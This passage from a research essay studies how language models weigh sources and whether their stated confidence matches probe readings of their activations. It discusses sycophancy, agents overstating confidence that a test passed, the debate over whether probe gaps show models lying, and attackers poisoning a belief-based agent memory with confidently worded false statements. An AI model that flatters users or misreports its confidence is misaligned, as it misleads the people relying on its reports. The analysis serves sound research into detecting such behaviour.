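α = own variance / (own variance + site's variance)

If the model's estimate has a standard deviation of 20, a site whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 should get a weight of 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. A site whose errors have a standard deviation of 40 should get 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2. The right weight therefore depends on the uncertainty in the model's estimate as well as on the site's accuracy.

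The size of the models' updates was almost uncorrelated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). These figures combine questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could hide an effect of reliability. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same error in the claim. The more reliable site produced the larger update in 51% or 52% of pairs, barely better than chance.

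The models' updates only weakly matched the sites' reliability, partly because the models had limited knowledge of which sites were reliable and partly because they used only some of what they knew. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before revising their estimates. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the independent ratings. The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the independent ratings.

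The 0.46 is one of the few direct measurements of whether a model's stated trust agrees with how far it moves its estimate. It shows a moderate link, but the model wrote its rating before revising its estimate, so the rating itself may have affected the size of the update, just as a remark such as "wait" may change the reasoning that follows it. When the same models updated without rating the site first, the independent ratings were even less related to their updates, and nobody knows what ratings the models would have given.

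Newer and larger models were no better at weighing sources, but they were better at resisting false figures. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Resisting false figures is useful, but it tests knowledge more than updating, because a Bayesian who has the right answer but is unsure of it should still adjust that belief when a reliable source disagrees.

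When prompted to weigh new evidence in a Bayesian way, the models made better use of source reliability, but they changed their beliefs too much overall and gave up correct answers more often.

### Authority and the user

A source that appears expert can influence a model even when its content should make the model distrust it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes tests in which six models reviewed statistical claims. Every model criticised a claim when it appeared alone and the prompt asked for a statistical review, but the criticism largely disappeared when the same claim was one of four sources. Adding a valid method and statistics made the weakest source the dominant one, and adding impossible statistics had nearly the same effect.

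It is reasonable to give weight to a sound method, because careful studies are more often right. An impossible statistic should reduce trust in a source, since a reliable one would almost never publish it. The models could detect this problem but failed to apply that knowledge when judging sources, and the gap remained even when prompts explicitly asked them to verify the claims. An agent that calls a source "rigorous" after reading several documents may therefore be describing the source's style.

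Users have a special status for an agent because they set its task and because training rewards replies they like. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe sycophancy as favouring answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. In Bayesian terms, a sycophantic agent may be applying too large a likelihood ratio to whatever the user says.

For example, an agent that has read a log might have a credence of 0.05 that a test passed. The user then says it did. If users say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the agent's credence should rise to about 0.17. An agent whose credence rose to 0.9 would have treated the remark as if its likelihood ratio were 171.

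An agent might also reply "You're right" while its credence stayed at 0.17, agreeing in words without overweighting the user's evidence. Its behaviour might reveal this, since an agent that was only being polite might run the test again, whereas one that believed the test had passed would move on to the next task.

The existing evidence does not clearly show that models overweight what users say. Ashkinaze and colleagues classify 8.2% of their trials as a "sycophantic cave", in which a model abandoned a correct answer. That is about 22% of the trials in which the first answer was correct. But the user was only passing on a news site's figure, so the model may have been deferring to the site. Jhang cites a 2026 finding that models defer more to an earlier answer when it is labeled as coming from a human expert. However, as mentioned earlier, models are more confident in an answer presented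 as their own than in the same answer from a user, which suggests that they do not overweight users.

An experimenter could settle this by attributing the same claim to the user in some trials and to a third person in others, while giving the model the same information about how often each is right. Any difference in how far the model's credence moved would then be deference to the user or bias against them.

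### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang tested a smaller change, varying how the evidence was presented but not its content. The materials came from a collection of image captions, each paired with a statement about the scene. Human writers had added one sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain until one hears of a water-splashing festival nearby.

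In half the trials the new sentence followed the words "Here is something else you learned", and in the other half it followed "Someone said that". The models gave a probability for the statement before and after the new sentence, in separate conversations. For each scene, Jhang calculated

movement = (probability after the supporting sentence − probability after the opposing sentence) / 2

The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a particular model run in a particular way, with 120 or 240 scenes per configuration. When the sentence was presented as something learned, all 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The tests found no reliable reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B. The table shows five of the 15.

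| Model | Movement when "learned" (points) | Reduction when "someone said" (points) | Wrong-way changes when "learned" | Wrong-way changes when "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

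The reduction looks small for anonymous hearsay, but it may be about right. If a report affects a conclusion only by making the reported sentence more credible, then

movement when reported / movement when learned = (c − u) / (1 − u)

where u is the credence in the sentence before the report and c is the credence after it. GPT-6.1 Sol kept about 79% of its movement. If u was 0.1, this implies that the report raised its credence in the sentence to about 0.81. Most people would believe an anonymous remark that passers-by were carrying umbrellas, so that isn't obviously too trusting. Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were too large or too small, because the materials specify only their direction.

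The wrong-way changes are harder to defend. A report from a doubtful source should move a belief less than a known fact would, but not in the opposite direction, unless the source is more likely to make a claim when the claim is false than when it is true. In the seven configurations for which Jhang gives both rates, the wording "someone said" increased the rate of wrong-way changes by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points. These changes remained a minority in all seven, and some were probably noise, since a small model's answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average when it answered the same question twice.

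Some reversals were too large to be noise. One caption described college football players in a game, and the opposing sentence said the players were all 10 years old. A version of Gemma 4 at first gave the statement about the scene a probability of 80%. The probability fell to 0% when the model had "learned" the players' ages, but rose to 100% when "someone said" this. On the Bayesian account, an unbelievable report should lower trust in the speaker and leave the probability slightly below 80%. A rise to 100% makes sense only if the model treated the remark as evidence that the opposite was true.

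Jhang suggests that this may reflect ordinary usage. People who bother to write "someone said" often doubt the claim, and a model may have learned to treat the phrase as a cue against what follows. The model might also be reasoning about the act of speaking instead of what the speaker said. In OLMo 2, nearly all the reduction came from supporting sentences, whose effect fell from 14.4 points to 4.7. In GPT-6.1 Sol, it came mainly from opposing sentences, which lowered the probability by 24.7 points when learned and 16.5 when reported. The experiment used only one wording for each condition, so it can't show whether a named or well-regarded speaker would produce the same pattern.

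Jhang also sometimes had the models give five weighted estimates instead of a single probability, and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers (at or below 5%, or at or above 95%) in all 15 configurations. The share fell from 42.0% to 4.9% for OLMo 2, and from 25.2% to 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Fewer extreme answers should make updates easier to measure, since stated certainty can hide them.

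However, the five estimates also made some models less responsive to evidence. OLMo 2's movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's did not reliably change. OLMo 2 had largely stopped distinguishing supporting from opposing evidence, but a researcher who saw only the drop in extreme answers might think it had become better at expressing uncertainty.

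The spread of the five estimates may also reflect trust. In an analysis that Jhang devised after seeing the main results, the spread in five of the configurations narrowed after the model "learned" something. It was 6% to 11% wider after "someone said" the same thing than after the model "learned" it. A model could thus express doubt about a source through the spread of its estimates as well as their average. However, the differences were less than 2 points, and two small models did not show the pattern.

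### Memories that store reliability

An agent that works over many sessions also has to decide what to keep when sources disagree. Most memory systems store statements and retrieve them later, which leaves the model to sort out contradictions. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies Nous, a memory system that instead stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as where someone works. Nous updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new statement, and records the probabilities before and after, the statement's surprisal and the supporting text.

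The Bayesian update brought no benefit on ordinary conversations. When Singh replaced it with a rule that kept the latest value, accuracy on 385 questions stayed about the same. People rarely contradicted themselves in these conversations, so the latest statement was usually right. The memory also gave every statement the same reliability, so it could not prefer a better source.

Singh then had a language model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording. Phrases such as "I think" or "if I recall" lowered the estimate, and "confirmed" or "definitely" raised it. Confident statements received an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In artificial scenarios with outdated or conflicting statements, Singh compared four ways of finding the current value:

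| Method | Accuracy when confident statements were usually right | Accuracy when confident statements were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian memory with estimated reliability | 100% | 0% |
| Keep the latest value | 67% | 42% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46% | 50% |
| Language model reads all the statements | 90% | 17% |

Storing reliability therefore helps when evidence conflicts and the reliability estimates are good. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the scenarios were built so that confidence and accuracy went together in four of the five types. The memory was in effect measuring how sure speakers sounded, which has all the weaknesses of stated confidence described earlier. An attacker can also write confidently, and when Singh phrased false statements with authority, they received an average reliability of 0.96.

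As a defence, Singh capped the reliability assigned to each statement according to the channel it came through, so that confident wording could not make a statement from an untrusted website highly trusted. In simulations, the cap stopped even large numbers of false statements from changing an established belief. But it also blocked true statements, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when accurate corrections came through a low-trust channel.

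The update formula probably explains part of both results. If a statement has reliability r and the fact has n possible values, the likelihood ratio in favour of the stated value over any other is

r × (n − 1) / (1 − r)

Suppose a project uses one of two databases, and the memory records a credence of 0.95 that it is MySQL. Someone then writes, "I think it's Postgres," which gets a reliability of 0.23. The likelihood ratio for Postgres is 0.23 / 0.77, or about 0.3, so the credence in MySQL rises to 0.98. The hedged statement has counted as evidence against Postgres, and a hundred more like it would strengthen the belief in MySQL further. With only two possible databases, any reliability below 0.5 has this effect.

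The testimony model avoids this because it treats an unreliable source as random, which brings the likelihood ratio down towards 1 but never below it. A memory built on that model would give weak statements little weight but still let them accumulate. It would need another protection against large numbers of false statements, such as checking whether they came from independent sources.

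## What follows when words and internal measurements disagree

Suppose an agent that has just repaired a program writes, "The test will almost certainly pass," while a probe on its activations gives that claim a probability of 0.55. It is tempting to conclude that the agent has overstated its confidence. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The measurement captures the model's credence in a claim.
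2. The words assert a credence in the same claim.
3. The measurement and the words concern the same state of the model.
4. The gap between them exceeds the noise of the methods.

If all four premises are true, the words misreport the credence, whether or not anything in the model aims to mislead. If any premise is false, the words may still be inaccurate, but their disagreement with the internal measurement doesn't show that they are. Someone who considers the premises independent and gives each a probability of 0.8 should give all four together a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

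Probes had been slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers had concluded that the models lied. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by sorting the disagreements by how confident the probe and the answer were. A confident, correct probe paired with a confident, wrong answer would suggest lying, but this pattern was rare on two of the three sets of questions. It was more common on the third, where the probe also made more errors. In most disagreements, the probe or the answer was uncertain.

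They also found that a weighted average of the probe's output and the model's answers did better than the probe alone in four of six cases. On science questions with GPT-J, the average was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model's answers. The answers must therefore have contained information that the probe missed, which would be hard to explain if the probe captured the model's whole belief and the answers only distorted it. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed.

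### Whether the measurement captures a credence

A probe trained on true and false statements picks out whatever in the activations best predicts the labels, and that may not be truth. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the readings of one well-known truth probe also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Yamin and colleagues object that labels supplied by researchers add outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the readings as the model's own beliefs.

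Information in a model's activations may play no part in what the model does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Sobotka and colleagues have a partial reply. Every later component of the network first applies a linear map to the activations, so the model's next step of computation can easily use anything a linear probe can recover. This shows only that the information was available, and the models' poor choices in the games suggest that they often did not use it.

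Researchers can avoid truth labels by training a probe to predict the model's final answer, as Boppana and colleagues did. Such a probe estimates how likely the model is to give an answer, which can differ greatly from the model's credence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 in answer B and always chooses the answer it considers most likely. It will choose B every time, so a perfectly calibrated probe would give B a probability of 1. If the model wrote "I'm not sure, it could be C," the remark would be accurate, but comparing it with the probe would suggest that the model was feigning doubt.

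### Controls, baselines and steering

A common reply to these doubts is to show that the probe reads something specific. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained a second probe to predict it. That probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then calculated

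selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network also did well on the control, it could have achieved its score on the real task largely by memorising.

A credence belongs to a claim in a context rather than to a word, so a probe for credence needs a different control. In a reasoning trace, the probe could use position as an obvious shortcut, since a model is usually surer near the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in probes that predict whether an activation copied from a trace will help the model answer directly. Copying worked more often from early positions, so a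 probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes could learn only the success rate at each position. The real probes outperformed them in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe that tracks an agent's credence through a long task should pass the same check.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe's accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity, which subtracts control accuracy from accuracy on the real task, can thus penalise a model for representing words in rich detail. Control tasks also don't test whether the model uses the information a probe reads, so even a highly selective probe may read information that the model ignores.

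A second reply is to train a baseline on the raw input. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns the detection of test questions in training data, requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Sobotka and colleagues trained a predictor on the raw history of play. It came close to their probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past actions, so the probe's success there is weak evidence that the model had inferred anything. The predictor stayed near chance on the Nash equilibrium, so the probe's success on that task is good evidence that the model had done some of the calculation.

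Steering directly tests whether a model uses the internal state a probe measures, but it needs controls too, because any large push to the activations may change the output. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. In the two smallest Llama models, they also steered by the same amount along 20 random directions. Only four of these models' eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one.

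The steering in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* changed models' stated confidence. The direction used for steering might control how sure the model is, or only how sure it sounds. If it represents the model's credence, steering along it should also change which bets the model accepts, what it checks and how it plans for failure.

### Whether the words assert that credence

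The second premise can fail because the words concern a different claim. Suppose the probe's 0.55 is a credence that the repair is correct, and the agent writes that the test will probably pass. If a correct repair passes with a probability of 0.98 and a faulty one with a probability of 0.8, the credence in a pass should be

0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.8 ≈ 0.90

The agent's remark would then be consistent with the probe's reading. Remarks about sources can be misread in the same way. An agent may truthfully say "I doubt this page" and still believe what the page reports, because it has learned the same thing elsewhere.

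An agent's words may also not express any credence. "That should do it!" may be a way of ending a message, and "Great catch, you're right" may be courtesy. An agent told to act as a confident salesman may follow the instruction without changing its mind about the product. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* shows how much instructions can change stated confidence. To build its steering directions, it asked models the same questions under 11 framings that called for different levels of confidence, and used questions that drew a confidence rating above 75% under one framing and below 25% under another. If a model's credence was the same under both framings, at most one of the two ratings could have matched it.

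On the easier multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues could predict a model's final answer from its activations well before another language model could predict it from the trace. They interpret this with Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Training that rewards correct final answers encourages a model to write relevant and mostly true traces, but gives it little reason to disclose early that it has settled on an answer. A trace that works through four options after the model has settled on one would be uninformative because it omits that fact, but it wouldn't assert a false credence. The statement "I need to recall the term" is harder to classify, since it could describe a doubt or simply begin an explanation.

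Researchers can test this premise by asking people to read the words in context and estimate what credence, if any, the writer is claiming. If readers who know about the salesman instruction don't infer a credence from "You'll love it," the remark shouldn't count as a misreport.

### One state or two

Most comparisons get the model's statements by asking for them, and the question changes the context. To measure this effect, Martorell and Bianchi read each probe over the model's response before the rating question, and again at the token where the rating would begin. Where probe and rating were clearly associated, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one explained 13.6%.

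Asking for a rating changed the probe readings. They differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from readings at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last response, which didn't mention feelings, changed them just as much. The median correlation between readings from consecutive turns was 0.50 in the original conversation and 0.12 when the rating question replaced the next message. A researcher who compared a rating with the state before the question would therefore find a mismatch even if the rating described the state after it quite well.

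These were feelings rather than credences, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. A credence about a test may be steadier, because the code and error messages are still in the context after the question. This needs checking, which is simple for anyone with access to activations: they can compare the same probe's readings before and after the question.

Spontaneous remarks avoid the problem because no question comes between the event and the words. The researcher reads the probe at the last token of the tool's output, before the agent has written anything about it. To get stated numbers and bets, the researcher still has to copy the transcript and add a question to each copy. Comparing probe readings from the original and the copy would show how much the question changed the reading.

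### The noise floor

Even if the first three premises hold, a gap may be no larger than the differences each method produces by itself. Suppose the agent's stated confidence averages 0.80 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.06 across paraphrases of the question. Probes trained with different wordings average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the gap between one rating and one probe is

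√(0.06² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.13

The gap of 0.15 is only slightly larger than that, so a single comparison would be very weak evidence. Repeating the same question with the same probe a thousand times would not help, because the wording of both would stay the same.

A probe's direction can vary greatly with the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises a test. The method subtracts the average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from those on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six versions of each announcement and paired them in every combination, keeping the task text the same, to get 36 directions per model. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees, while two directions built from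 the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995.

Depending on the wording, the correlation between model size and score across four models also ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Noël attributes 0.8% of the variation in scores to the models themselves. A study that uses a single wording has a reliability of 0.018 for comparing models, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise that to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

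Researchers build many truth probes by the same subtraction, but usually from statements that vary more than Noël's prompts did, so those probes may depend less on any one phrasing. Even so, Noël's result makes a single probe weak evidence that a model is misreporting. A researcher would need to build probes from several wordings and find that most of them disagree with what the model says.

Some probe errors are constant instead of random. Averaging doesn't remove a constant error, but subtracting one reading from another can. If a probe's log odds are always 1 below the model's true log odds, the difference between readings before and after a test result is still correct. The probe can therefore help show that an agent misreported how much its belief changed, even when the error is too large to judge whether the agent misreported how strong the belief was.

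### Why agreement proves little

An agent's words and a probe's readings can also match because both respond to the same cue. An error message in capital letters might make the agent write "surprising" and also lower the probe's reading. If each effect occurs independently in 90% of failed runs, the two will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of those runs.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe can respond almost entirely to layout. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B learned to separate standard test questions from ordinary chat messages. When Devbunova rewrote chat messages in the layout of a test, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When test questions were written as conversation, it labelled none of them as tests. If the model had said "this looks like an exam" whenever it was given a multiple-choice layout, its remarks would have agreed almost perfectly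 with the probe, though both would have been tracking layout.

Including both layouts in both classes during training reduced the error on rewritten chat messages to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test items. A study of surprise could similarly pair alarming and plain error messages with both expected and unexpected failures.

Agreement between a rating and a probe should also be specific to the state being measured. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, a rating had a stronger association with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Ratings also changed little when the question asked how the user seemed instead of the model. A comparable check for an agent's credence would be to ask the agent what a colleague who had not seen the evidence would expect. If the answer changed along with the agent's own credence, the probe and the words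 might both reflect the general mood of the conversation.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the matter, an experiment could extend the configuration-file test described earlier to a task with known likelihoods. For example, an agent has to find out whether a web service's fault lies in its cache or its database. Log files show that the two causes are equally common and how often a diagnostic check has timed out under each. The agent reads the logs, runs the check and gets a timeout.

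By editing the logs, the researcher varies how probable the timeout was and how much it bears on the cause of the fault:

| Timeout | Probability if the cache is at fault | Probability if the database is at fault | Overall probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and relevant | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Rare and irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Common and relevant | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 9 |
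| Common and irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A relevant timeout should raise the credence that the cache is at fault from 0.5 to 0.9, whether the timeout was rare or common, while an irrelevant one should leave it at 0.5.

The third factor is source reliability. The agent receives the result through a monitor, and a maintenance file indicates that the monitor relays the true result either always or only half the time. The rest of the time, the unreliable monitor reports at random, giving a timeout with the same probability as timeouts have overall. Both monitors therefore report timeouts equally often, but when the monitor is unreliable, the likelihood ratio of a relevant timeout falls from 9 to 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, and the credence should rise only to 0.7. In every condition, half the runs use a plain message and half an alarming one, so that tone isn't correlated with any of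 the three factors.

The researcher estimates the agent's credences from its stated numbers, repeated answers and bets, using copies of the transcript from just before and just after the result. For the original run, the researcher uses several probes trained on other tasks and with varied wordings. These probes must outperform a control task and a baseline trained on the text of the logs. These measurements also show whether the agent learned the likelihoods at all.

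Raters read the original agent's next message, with the result and the logs removed, and score separately whether it expresses a failed expectation, a change of view or distrust of the monitor. Nobody asks the agent about surprise or trust, and messages that express none of the three are scored too. About 80 runs in each condition give the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in such remarks from 20% to 40% of runs.

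If an agent's remarks reflect its credences, it should say "unexpected" more often about rare timeouts than common ones, whether or not they are relevant. It should say "This changes my view" more often about relevant timeouts than irrelevant ones, and this difference should be larger with the reliable monitor. Its expressions of distrust should depend on what the maintenance file says. If the agent is merely imitating how people write, the frequency of all these remarks should depend on the alarming message and hardly at all on the logs.

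A model could pass this first part through more sophisticated imitation, by estimating how surprised a person who had read the logs would be and writing accordingly. If it had already written in its trace that timeouts were rare, it might also take its expectation from that statement. The researcher should therefore analyse runs with and without such statements separately, and then intervene.

A researcher can change the model's internal estimate without changing the text by steering the model, from the result onwards, towards the state it has when timeouts are common. The effect should be compared with that of steering in random directions by the same amount. If the agent's bets on timeouts change and it expresses surprise less often, that would be strong evidence that its remarks report the estimate. If only the bets change, the remarks have some other source, and if only the remarks change,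 the steering direction probably controls tone. The researcher should also check that steering barely changes the model's estimate of how surprised a colleague would be. If that estimate changes too, the model may still be imitating an informed person.

The other intervention changes the words. After the result, the researcher inserts "That's surprising" in one copy and a neutral sentence such as "The check has finished" in a second, and deletes any remark the agent made in a third. If the agent's bets on the cause of the fault change more after the remark than after the neutral sentence, the words help cause the change of belief, though the agent's own remarks could still report such changes too.

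The experiment could also be inconclusive. If a model's stated numbers, bets and probe readings disagreed widely before the timeout arrived, and no steering direction changed its bets, the first premise would fail for that model. There would then be no measured credence to compare its remarks with.
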